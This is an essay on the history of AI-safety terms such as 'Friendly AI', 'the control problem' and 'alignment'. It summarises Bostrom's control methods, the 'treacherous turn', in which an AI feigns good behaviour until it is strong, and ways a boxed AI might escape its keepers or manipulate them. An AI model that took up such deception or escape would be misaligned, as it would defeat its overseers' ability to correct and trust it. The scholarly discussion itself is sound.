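One commenter thought the post naive, writing that the term was deliberately ambiguous, to get people "to agree that it's a good thing before they know what it means". Another replied that this wasn't sinister, because you can't know exactly what a sorting algorithm is without knowing how to sort with it. People discussing an algorithm nobody has invented can therefore only say what they would like it to do. A third pointed out that people can want an algorithm that can't exist. They once hoped for a general method of telling whether any given program will ever stop, but Turing proved that there isn't one.

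The first commenter was right about the effect of the word "friendly". Opposing Friendly AI is awkward in the same way as opposing a "fair tax", and critics had to begin by explaining that they didn't favour unfriendly AI. But there is no evidence that Yudkowsky chose the word as a trick, and he had spent hundreds of pages explaining what he meant by it.

### One man's word, and the institute's new name

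The complaint that "Friendly AI" belonged to one man peaked in March 2014, when an anonymous editor proposed deleting Wikipedia's article on it. The record of the debate, Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* (2014), shows how closely critics tied the term to Yudkowsky. The proposer called it a neologism and suggested "Yudkowskian Machine ethics" as more accurate. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had clashed with Yudkowsky before, asked whether the concept was more than "the idiosyncratic speculations of one person and his friends". But he thought AI friendliness in general was worth studying, and had just given a conference paper on it. Another editor sneered at Yudkowsky's lack of formal schooling.

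Bostrom's fellow transhumanist David Pearce disagreed with Yudkowsky's theory but voted to keep the article, arguing that people should criticise the idea, not delete it. Others found independent discussions of the idea in a journal and in an academic book on economics. The article was kept after eight days.

Hibbard, Goertzel, Allen, Loosemore and the Wikipedia editors all criticized Friendly AI. When they objected to the term, it was because it was vague, because it made one theory sound like the whole subject, or because of whose term it was. None of them said that the word "friendly" sounded childish, though that would have been a natural objection.

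The Singularity Institute had a similar problem with its own name, and gave it up on 30 January 2013. The immediate reason was that in December 2012 it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. Supporters had also long complained that outsiders associated "Singularity" with Ray Kurzweil.

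The institute then did market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded "too narrow or 'partisan'", and warned that its work might change while its name stayed the same. MIRI (2013) therefore presented the vagueness of "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" as an advantage, and compared it with names such as the Stanford AI Laboratory. The mission stayed the same, but the institute had handed over its conference and its training in rational thinking to others and would now concentrate on technical research. For that it needed to recruit mathematicians and computer scientists, whom a partisan name would discourage.

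The institute's name had never included "Friendly AI", so the name change didn't directly affect the term. Yudkowsky was still using it in October 2013, in a discussion with Karnofsky and others recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). But researchers who didn't want to work at an institute with a partisan name were unlikely to want a partisan name for their subject, and in 2014 people around the institute began looking for another term.

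## The control problem

In 2014, while people around Yudkowsky's institute were looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI", Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* popularized a rival term, "the control problem". The book became a bestseller, so the phrase reached many people who had never heard of Friendly AI. It was an odd successor, because Yudkowsky had based his theory on the belief that people should not try to control a superintelligence at all.

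### Yudkowsky's case against control

The January 2001 exchange that contains the earliest known use of "unFriendly" began with a dilemma from Eugene Leitl. He wrote that an AI people can build and control is "next to useless", fit for sorting trash, delivering goods, keeping the house tidy and driving a car, while a useful AI is uncontrollable. Yudkowsky replied that an uncontrollable AI could still be friendly. Nor does control guarantee friendliness, since an AI might obey its owner perfectly and do terrible harm because the owner ordered it to.

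Five months later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used this distinction to argue against control. His contrasting example was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which first appeared in full in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the other two.

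Yudkowsky compared controlling an AI with these laws to building a starship with *Star Trek*'s warp drive. He thought programmers could not install the laws, because an AI's decisions come from its thoughts, which nobody can specify in advance. Even if they could, he thought the laws would set the programmers against the AI, when the task was "creating a Friendly will, not controlling an unFriendly will".

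He described how such a contest would go:

1. The programmers impose a rule that the AI's own reasoning treats as a mistake.
2. A self-improving AI corrects its mistakes, so they add an inhibition to protect the rule.
3. The AI might remove the inhibition, so they add another to protect that one.
4. Any new line of thought might lead the AI around the rule, so they cut such thoughts short.
5. They come to prefer a stupid AI, because every sign of ability has become a danger.

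Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp". It leads back to Leitl's dilemma, since the programmers can control their AI only by making it less useful. When people asked him how to keep a self-modifying AI from modifying its goals, he answered, "You don't!" He thought the designers should get the AI to see bad changes as bad. His example was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but cared about people and knew that they would get hurt if he did.

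This argument works well for an AI that already has good goals, but less well for the period before its makers know whether it does. Yudkowsky thought it "conservative" to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force, so he wanted a design that didn't depend on constraint. But a cautious designer would also assume that the goals might be wrong, and would want some restraint on the AI while it was too weak to escape. Bostrom later took roughly this position.

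### Earlier uses of the phrase

People discussed controlling intelligent machines long before Bostrom's book. Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that their makers could not effectively control, and Good's optimism depended on people learning how to keep an ultraintelligent machine "under control".

Engineers already used "control problem" as a technical term. In control engineering, it means choosing the inputs that will make a system behave as someone wants. If *x* is the state of the system and *u* is the input, the system changes according to

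d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*),

and the engineer looks for the *u* that keeps some total cost, ∫*L*(*x*, *u*) d*t*, as low as possible. For an aircraft's autopilot, *x* includes position and speed, *u* is the setting of the engines and control surfaces, and *L* might combine the distance from the planned course with the fuel burnt. AI researchers had a different meaning. In a 1985 paper Barbara Hayes-Roth defined "the control problem" as the question of which of its possible actions an AI system should perform next. In her sense, the AI does the controlling.

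The engineering sense is closer to Bostrom's, but it makes his problem sound easier than it is. An engineer has a usable model of how the aircraft will respond, *f*, and can write down the cost, *L*. Nobody can predict in detail how a superintelligence would respond, and nobody has written down what humanity wants from it. Unlike an aircraft, a superintelligence could also foresee attempts to correct it and plan around them.

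Mainstream AI researchers had begun to discuss long-term control a few years before Bostrom's book. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, with a subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, and Control" (*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

The earliest known use of the full phrase in connection with superintelligence is in the title of a talk, "Superintelligence: The Control Problem", given on 26 October 2011 to Cerberus, the philosophy, politics and economics society at Balliol College, Oxford. The evidence is *Superintelligence* (2015), a notice on the website of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute posted the notice four years after the talk, so the dating depends on the notice giving the original title. The phrase is made up of ordinary words, so someone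 may well have used it in this sense earlier.

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, is about oracle AIs, which only answer questions. It has "control" in its subtitle and sets out to "analyse and critique various methods of control", but its abstract refers to the general problem only as "this issue". The paper considers ways of shaping an oracle's motives as well as ways of confining it, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Two years later, Bostrom used the same two kinds of method to organise his account of the control problem.

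### Bostrom's two principal-agent problems

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide that an owl would be a great help to them. Most of the flock flies off to look for an owl egg, though one sparrow, Scronkfinkle, wants to learn how to tame owls before bringing one home. Two or three birds stay behind to work on this without an owl to practise on, and fear that the others will return before they have solved "the control problem". Bostrom dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

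In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". The definition does not specify the means of control. He thought that people would probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences. The problem therefore had to be solved before a superintelligence existed. John Danaher, a legal scholar who wrote a series of blog posts on the book, made the same point in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). He described the control problem as one that engineers face when they create a superintelligence "or, rather, when they create the precursor" to one.

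Bostrom analysed the problem with an idea from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ and whom the principal can't fully supervise. Building a superintelligence involves two of these:

- **Sponsor and developers.** Whoever pays for the project needs the people who build the AI to do what the sponsor wants. This is a familiar problem between humans, and organisations have familiar remedies, such as background checks and independent oversight.
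- **Developers and AI.** The developers need the AI to act in their interests. This problem is new, and the usual remedies may fail.

A trial period may reveal little about a superintelligence, even though it can teach an employer a lot about an employee. An AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, since people would otherwise shut it down or change it. Good behaviour in tests therefore doesn't distinguish a good AI from a bad one that is biding its time. Bostrom called the moment when such an AI becomes strong enough to stop pretending the "treacherous turn".

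Readers have disagreed about whether "the control problem" covers both relationships. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for a LessWrong reading group on the book, includes both. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the term only for the relationship between humans and the AI. This narrower meaning, which leaves out the sponsor, became the usual one. Developers who solved only this part of the problem would have an AI that faithfully did whatever they wanted. The term "friendly AI" had at least implied a benefit to humanity, whereas a dictator could solve the control problem and use the AI for his own ends.

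### Restraint and motives

Bostrom divided the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. He described four main methods of each kind:

| Kind | Method | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | A sealed computer that communicates only by text | It may talk its keepers into letting it out |
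| Capability control | Incentives | Rewards that people hand out for cooperation | It may expect to do better by seizing them |
| Capability control | Stunting | Slow hardware, or data about a single subject | Too little is unsafe and too much makes the AI useless |
| Capability control | Tripwires | A fake internet port that shuts the AI down if used | It may recognise the trap |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Asimov's laws | People can't say exactly what they value |
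| Motivation selection | Domesticity | An AI that wants only to answer questions | "Having little effect on the world" is hard to define |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Coherent extrapolated volition | The process for finding values may itself be wrong |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | A copy of a human mind, made more intelligent | Its motives may change as it grows |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky classify Asimov's laws differently. In 2001 Yudkowsky used them as his example of controlling an AI's will instead of creating a good one. In Bostrom's scheme they are a crude attempt to create a good will, because a robot that truly had the laws as its goals would want to obey them. *Superintelligence 14*, the reading group's next post, gives them as the famous example of direct specification. Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, also counts as an attempt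 to create a good will in Bostrom's scheme, so Yudkowsky had supplied one of the leading solutions to the control problem even though he had rejected control.

Bostrom spent several pages on how to confine an AI. An AI without robot arms might still send radio signals by moving electrons around its circuits in the right pattern, so its operators would need to shield it. It might manipulate them in conversation, so they could restrict it to text and then to answering yes or no. Complete isolation would make it useless, and even then, anyone who measured its power consumption or examined its memory after shutdown would receive information from it. An AI that expected this could break down in whatever way made people most likely to switch it on again.

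Keeping an AI ignorant is no more reliable. An AI given only facts about peptide chemistry might use what the data include and omit to infer what instruments human scientists have, how they work and what kind of minds designed them. Bostrom thought a sufficiently superior mind could learn a lot just by examining its own code.

His most precise proposal is an incentive scheme. The AI's makers generate a series of secret number keys before building it, and design it to value receiving them. They hand out the keys one at a time while the AI cooperates, and can quickly destroy the rest if it tries to seize them. The first key gives the AI 99 per cent of the satisfaction it could ever get, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on.

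Call the total 1, so that the next key is worth 0.99 and all the later ones together are worth 0.01. Suppose that rebelling carries a 2 per cent risk of losing the next key. Even if a successful rebellion were certain to secure all the later keys, the AI would expect at most

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802.

If it cooperates, with a 1 per cent risk of losing each key, it expects

0.99 × (0.99 + 0.01) = 0.99.

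The AI therefore cooperates, however much power it could gain by rebelling, because it hardly values power. But if it thinks there is a 3 per cent chance each time that its keepers will break their promise or fail to notice that it has done its part, cooperation is worth only 0.97 and rebellion becomes the better choice. Bostrom raised this objection himself, observing that the record of human reliability is "something other than a straight line of unerring perfection". The keepers also have to know whether the AI's work is good for them before they reward it.

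The scheme works only if the AI's makers can first give it a precise desire for the keys. Bostrom acknowledged that it combines incentives with motivation selection. Another possibility he considered, which he called "anthropic capture", also combines the two. An AI with modest, easily satisfied goals might behave well because it suspects that it lives in a computer simulation whose makers will reward it for cooperating. That prospect would have less influence on an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, because it could make far more of them if its world were real and would act mainly on that assumption.

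A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* asked whether there were any solutions besides capability control and motivation selection. Someone replied that an agent acts because it has a goal and has worked out that the action will achieve it, so changing the action requires changing either the goal or the reasoning. The same person then noticed a third option, which is to change the world so that different actions achieve the goal. Incentives do this. Bostrom classified them as capability control, although they don't remove any capability.

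Bostrom did not expect capability control to be enough, because although a severely stunted AI would be safe, someone else would eventually build one without the restrictions. He thought that boxes and tripwires might protect a project during development, while its AI was still improving and its makers were still correcting mistakes. He spent about nine pages of the chapter on the control problem on capability control and five on motivation selection, but later devoted two whole chapters, 43 pages in all, to choosing an AI's values and getting the AI to adopt them. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), an interview two months after the book came out, he said that "a big part of the challenge" was to identify a final goal that would truly benefit humanity, and then to work out how to build the first superintelligence with that goal.

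"The control problem" was thus a broad heading. In another interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that one of his aims had been to break a big problem into smaller ones, to give academics who accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous something specific to study. AI Impacts' later *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* kept his classification, defining direct specification, domesticity and indirect normativity each as "an approach to the control problem".

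### What readers heard

*Superintelligence 14* begins its summary with the sentence "One way to control an AI is to design its motives." This follows from Bostrom's definition but sounds strange in ordinary English, where controlling someone means making them do what you want when they might prefer something else. Parents who raise a kind daughter influence what she does as an adult, but we wouldn't normally say that they control her. People who encountered the phrase "control problem" without reading the book pictured a powerful machine straining against its restraints, an impression that Bostrom's owl, boxes and tripwires did not discourage, and some later complained that the term sounded adversarial.

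Some reviewers treated the control problem as a matter of switching the AI off. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had neglected simple ways of pulling the plug, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". It also quotes Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, who expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, as they correct other engineering mistakes. Bostrom answered in his 2014 interview that even systems with no will of their own can be hard to turn off, and he asked where the off-switch for the Internet was. He also asked whether the other great apes would have a much better chance against us if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck.

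Clegg and Kelly are right about any AI that lets people switch it off or reprogram it. Whether a very capable AI would allow this depends on its goals, so their remedies assume that someone has already solved the motivational part of the control problem.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar quoted Bostrom's definition accurately and still turned the subject into a contest. According to Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, Bostrom has humans playing a complicated strategy game that they are bound to lose, because their opponent is much cleverer. Agar thought that this mixes up two claims:

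- AI research is likely to produce a superintelligence that will form the goal of wiping out humanity, and we will then be unable to stop it.
- If a superintelligence forms that goal, we will be unable to stop it.

Agar accepted the second but thought that Bostrom needed the first to justify delaying AI. He then argued that the first is false. He distinguished problems we can expect to solve by continuing present work, such as building an electric car with a longer range, from those we can't, such as fetching a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past, and he put the control problem in the first group. Computers had become good at chess and quizzes long before they could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so he expected the ability to form plans and carry them out to develop gradually. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it couldn't plan a trip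 to Christchurch, the answer to one of its questions. He concluded that people would live with clumsy agents before they met sophisticated ones, and would have time to make them friendly.

Agar's solution concerns what AIs will want, so it belongs under motivation selection. Bostrom had counted such approaches as ways of solving the control problem, but Agar presented his as an alternative to it. Agar's distinction between the two claims is useful, but Bostrom had argued for the first on the grounds that most goals would lead a sufficiently powerful AI to remove people as an obstacle. The treacherous turn is also a problem for Agar, because good behaviour from clumsy agents is little evidence of how agents clever enough to pretend would behave.

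*Superintelligence cannot be contained* has the same mismatch between its definition and its main result. Its authors define the control problem as getting a superintelligence to act in accordance with human interests, and they tabulate both of Bostrom's kinds of method. But their proof is about containment, and it adapts Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop:

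1. Suppose that a perfect safety checker could look at any program and its data and always say correctly whether it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program *T*, and write a new program that runs *T* and then, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if *T* stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops, which Turing proved that no program can always do.

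A perfect checker, which would admit every safe program and stop every dangerous one, therefore can't exist. This doesn't rule out a stricter checker that rejects any program it can't prove safe. As with Legg's result about prediction, designers might still prove that one particular AI is safe. The title says only that people cannot *contain* a superintelligence, and a reader who took "control" to mean containment would wrongly conclude that the control problem was insoluble.

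More than a decade after the book, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still distinguishes a narrow control problem, how humans can remain in control of a superintelligent system, from a wider one, how to make sure that an AI will turn out to be good by human standards. It credits the narrow sense to Bostrom and the wide one to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The distinction is sound, but crediting Bostrom with the narrow sense is a mistake, since the chapter cited for it also covers motivation selection.

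### "AI control" and "the problem of control"

Researchers who took up the word after 2014 also disagreed about its scope. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, used "control" in a narrow sense, for one of four areas of research on making AI robust, alongside verification, validity and security. Control covered how people could keep meaningful control of a system once it was running, but not whether its designers had specified the right behaviour, which came under validity.

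Paul Christiano, who later helped develop ways to train AI systems from human feedback, used the wider sense. In 2016, on a blog called "AI control", he used the term to mean getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. "AI control" is now also the name of a research programme on using AIs safely even if they may not be trustworthy.

Bostrom also kept to the wide sense in *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, slides for a talk in January 2017. He listed three things people could do to make a good outcome more likely: "solve intelligence", "solve scalable control" and solve the problem of AI governance. The technical research he listed included interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI system, and inverse reinforcement learning, which lets a system infer someone's goals from their behaviour but does not restrain the system.

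Bostrom also brought back the social questions that the narrow reading of the control problem had left out, by pairing control with governance. He considered what would happen if AI developers shared their science and code, and suggested that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest rival in a secretive world, a few months ahead in an open one, and not ahead at all if everyone shared everything. If making a finished AI safe takes six more months of work, a developer with a two-year lead has time to do it, but one with no lead will be overtaken by a rival that skips it. A technical solution to the control problem could then exist but go unused.

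Russell gave the term its most prominent use since Bostrom's book when he subtitled his 2019 book *Human Compatible* "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control". He had reservations about the term, as did researchers at MIRI. He proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and that are uncertain what those preferences are, rather than machines under stronger restraints. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want. *Creating Friendly AI* made a similar argument for why an uncertain AI would welcome correction. Russell was therefore using "control" for a design that shared its central idea with Friendly AI, eighteen years after Yudkowsky had rejected control.

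Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses "AI Control Problem" for both capability and motivational control, and calls it "the definitive challenge" of AI safety. He also complained that the problem was "ill-defined", and not only in its wording, because nobody had shown whether it was solvable, partly solvable or unsolvable. He concentrated on what he thought was the worst case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, and reported general agreement that capability control could only be temporary.

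Wikipedia once had an article called "AI control problem", and copies of it on the site Encyclopedia show the term losing ground. *AI-Control Problem* (2022) reproduces a version whose latest reference dates from January 2018. It defines the problem as how to build a superintelligent agent that will aid its creators, and how to avoid accidentally building one that will harm them. It lists two strategies, "capability control" and "motivational control". In what appears to be a later version, "the control problem" is still the name of the whole subject, but the second strategy, which most people thought essential, is called "alignment", and capability control is only a possible supplement to it. Wikipedia now has separate articles called "AI alignment" and "AI capability control".

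### Loss of control

Officials took up a different phrase, "loss of control". In 2014 the founders of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a review of the effects of AI, had listed "Loss of Control of AI systems" among its topics. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* quotes questions from that entry, including whether "such dystopic outcomes" are possible and what research could help prevent them.

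Ten years later the phrase was common in public warnings. In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter warning of risks ranging from entrenched inequality to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". In January 2025 a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned. It described loss of control as a hypothetical future situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The second edition, published in February 2026, kept the term.

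Regulators then began to impose duties concerning loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists it as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess if they sign the code. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury.

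"Loss of control" is easier to use in a law than "the control problem" because it refers to an event that can be dated and reported to an emergency office, while the control problem is a task for researchers. Under the California law, even a model far less capable than the superintelligence Bostrom described could cause a reportable incident if it escaped its developer's control for an hour and somebody got hurt.

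The phrase implies that someone had control to begin with, so it fits an AI that escapes its operators' control better than one that nobody ever controlled. It doesn't fit an AI that harms people by carrying out its owner's orders. It also doesn't indicate why the system stopped obeying. The EU's AI Act of 2024 had suggested a cause when it mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and by then lawmakers could use "alignment" without explaining it.

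## How "alignment" was adopted, 2014 to 2020

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, hardly anyone in AI used "alignment" as the name of a problem or a field. Researchers sometimes wrote that a machine's goals should be aligned with human values, but they used "aligned" as an ordinary word, interchangeable with "match". By the end of that year Stuart Russell had written of "the value alignment problem", and MIRI had defined "aligned" in a research agenda. By the end of 2020 the word was in the names of a newsletter, a web forum and a team at OpenAI, and on the cover of a popular book. Most of these steps can be dated from documents, some more exactly than others. The documents don't establish who first suggested the word, and people who were there have given slightly different accounts.

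### A paper from 2002

The phrase "value alignment" had been in print for twelve years by 2014. *User-agent value alignment* (2002), by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, was presented at a symposium on "Safe Learning Agents" held by AAAI, the main American association for AI research. Shapiro had a master's degree in AI and a doctorate in management science, according to his profile from SERC, a systems engineering research centre, and the paper draws on both fields.

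Shapiro and Shachter's paper starts from the principal-agent problem, the idea from economics that Bostrom later used to explain the control problem. A principal who can't trust an agent normally offers it incentives. Shapiro and Shachter complicated this by making the principal a person and the agent a technology that can perceive and do only a few things. The two describe the situation in different terms. For example, a passenger may care about arriving rested, while the software driving the car can represent only speed, distance and braking.

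They identified the conditions that must hold before the person can trust such an agent. They also gave a constructive proof, one that shows how to create these conditions, that doing so is always possible. But their agent was an artefact with a limited repertoire, so the result doesn't address Bostrom's worry about an agent that can outwit its principal.

Few people noticed the paper. It had 18 citations when the researcher David Dalrymple ("davidad") wrote a history of the term, some time after 2020, in reply to a question on LessWrong, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Dalrymple thought it equally plausible that Russell had or had not taken the phrase from the paper. Nothing in Russell's writings of 2014 points to it. "Value" and "alignment" are both common words in economics and management, so two people could easily have combined them independently.

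### Russell's essay

In November 2014 Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate, ran a conversation called "The Myth of AI". Most contributors thought fears of superintelligence were exaggerated, but Russell (2014) disagreed in *Of myths and moonshine*. His title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

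Russell was worried about machines that make very good decisions, not machines that become conscious or malevolent. A "good" decision here is one that scores highly on a utility function written by a human designer. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted him as saying that this function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", which are hard to pin down. He added that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

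He gave a short mathematical reason why a small omission can do great harm. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hurt the objective and may improve it slightly. For example, a machine might divide 100 units of water between two factories and a river, with an objective that counts only what the factories produce. Here *n* is 3 and *k* is 2, and the best plan leaves the river dry. The machine would do this without any hostility to the fish, because its designers left them out of the objective.

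Russell wanted researchers to change the aim of their field from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and to treat this as part of their work, as fusion researchers treat containment. He did not think that regulating basic research was the answer. He also wrote that people would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that work around humans. He did not explain "aligned" or "the value alignment problem", or present either term as new.

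The essay got more attention than the 2002 paper. Bostrom's institute told its readers that Russell was describing the institute's position. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Russell advised, summarised his argument on 8 December in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

### MIRI's research agenda

The second document followed on 23 December, when MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a report by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The report set out three challenges for anyone who wants smarter-than-human AI to be good for humanity:

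1. How can we create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given?
2. How can we formally specify beneficial goals?
3. How can we make sure that the agent helps its programmers to improve its design, given that the first version will contain mistakes?

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, used "aligned", short for "aligned with human interests", to describe any system more intelligent than people that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

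Most of the agenda concerns the first challenge, which they described as finding an architecture that is "alignable in the first place". They illustrated it with a 2002 experiment in which a program that evolves electronic circuits had to produce an oscillator, a device that generates a regular signal. The program turned tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have shown this possibility. They expected a superintelligence to find far stranger solutions, so they thought good test results would not be enough and designers would need a theory of why the system would keep working as intended.

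Another of their examples doesn't involve ethics. A machine's only goal is to have as much diamond as possible. Its programmers have defined diamond as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, but the machine may come to model the world in terms of quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer basic. It then has to find the diamonds in its new model. If it can't, it isn't alignable, however well its makers have chosen its goal.

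The report did not use "aligned" consistently. Its definition requires an aligned system to pursue its goals reliably, but soon afterwards the report states that reliable, error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if they are "aligned with human interests". This second use treats reliability as separate from alignment, so "aligned" must mean having the right goals. The document that introduced the term thus used it in a wide and a narrow sense within two pages. On the next page, the report refers to issues "relevant to alignment in particular", using the noun without "value" before it or "with human interests" after it.

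### Who proposed the word?

Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, has given the fullest account of how "alignment" was adopted. He recalls that in 2014 Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace the term "the Friendly AI problem", and that both disliked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use it in public. In another comment, Bensinger wrote that Russell suggested the term before anyone had used it publicly.

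This testimony comes from inside one of the two parties, but some of it is second-hand. Bensinger wrote the longer account after a brief talk with Yudkowsky and told readers to treat it with some skepticism. He had shown it to Soares, who skimmed it and thought it didn't quite match his own recollections, but did not say which parts he doubted. The account runs from 2001 to the institute's later strategy, and only a few sentences cover the naming, so Soares's remark neither confirms nor refutes that part.

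Someone who had hosted Russell at an event asked him about the name and reported that he said he had not coined it. We don't have his exact words or the exact question. The two accounts can both be true, because Bensinger's story requires only that Russell suggested the word to MIRI, which he could have done without inventing it. Yudkowsky wrote that Russell coined "value alignment problem", but the title of the 2002 paper makes it doubtful that he coined the "value alignment" part.

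Dalrymple told the story differently. In his chronology Russell used the phrase in the essay, Bensinger picked it up from there, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. That would make the essay MIRI's source, with no need for a conversation. The surviving dates bear on the question:

| Date in 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Drafts of MIRI's agenda still say "Friendly AI" |
| 14 November | Date on the Edge conversation |
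| By 20 November | MIRI's drafts say "aligned AI" |
| By the end of November | Readers are discussing Russell's essay |
| 23 December | MIRI publishes the agenda |

The dates of the drafts come from Bensinger, who seems to have checked them instead of relying on memory. They don't settle whether Dalrymple's account is right, because it is unclear when Russell's reply appeared. In favour of that account, MIRI switched within a week of the date on the conversation, and its staff were reading the conversation by 18 November, when MIRI (2014) posted a comment on it. But 14 November is the date of the conversation as a whole, and one reader regretted that Russell's reply had appeared much later than the others. If it appeared after 20 November, MIRI can't have learned the word from it, and a private suggestion becomes the most likely explanation. If it appeared before then, the dates fit either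 account.

According to Bensinger's notes, MIRI's drafts had used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" even before the switch, and some of its earlier papers had mentioned aligning AI with human values in passing. In those four weeks, the institute replaced "Friendly" with "aligned" as its standard label. Russell may well have prompted that change, which is a smaller contribution than inventing the term.

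A third origin story appears in the New York Times article *If ‘All Models Are Wrong’* (2021), which states that "alignment problem" began in economics, as a way to describe systems and incentives that fail to serve our goals. The article gives no example of the phrase in an economic text. It may be right about the idea, since economists have long written about aligning the interests of managers and owners, and the 2002 paper borrowed its problem from them. But no document supports it as an account of how the term reached AI researchers in 2014.

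### Russell's other names for the problem

Russell may have recommended "alignment" to MIRI, but he never committed himself to it as a name for the whole problem. He kept using "value alignment", mostly for one method of solving it, inverse reinforcement learning, which he explained in a later answer on Edge. In his example, a household robot that sees its owner making coffee in the morning can infer that people sometimes want coffee. If the owner is English, the robot's lesson is instead "the desirability of tea in all circumstances". Each robot learns what its owner wants and acts on that, without coming to want a drink itself.

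Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the robot begins by thinking it equally likely that its owner prefers tea or coffee, and knows that people choose the drink they prefer nine times out of ten. After it has seen the owner choose tea once, the chance that the owner prefers tea is 90 per cent. After a second time it is

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 98.8%.

Human values are harder to learn than this because, as Russell conceded, people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. The calculation allows for some mistakes, but only if the robot knows how often people make them.

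Russell used several terms in an undated set of lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He proposed "provably beneficial AI", used "value alignment" as the heading for inverse reinforcement learning, and urged his audience to start early on "the problem of control". He also promised theorems about "probably approximately aligned" learning, a pun on "probably approximately correct" learning. The latter is a standard theory of when a program that learns from examples is likely to be nearly right.

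Russell used the terms the same way in *AI*, a talk for MIRI, where he again proposed "provably beneficial AI" and kept "value alignment" for the method. His slides from January 2017, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), list four ways to get good AI systems: restricting what the system is for, putting constraints on a smart system, value alignment, and "other". Since value alignment is one of the four ways, it can't also be the name of the problem. In another talk that month, Russell (2017) wanted to reorient AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". His research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses a third term, "human-compatible".

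Dalrymple lists the names Russell moved through, from "robustly beneficial" to "provably beneficial" and finally "the problem of control", which is in the subtitle of his 2019 book. The slides suggest that he used most of them at once. He also published an essay on BBVA OpenMind under the name "provably beneficial AI". Later he doubted even the word "value". In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he recommended speaking of human preferences because readers took "values" to mean moral principles, when he also meant things like getting the right pizza.

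### "Robust and beneficial" and "AI safety"

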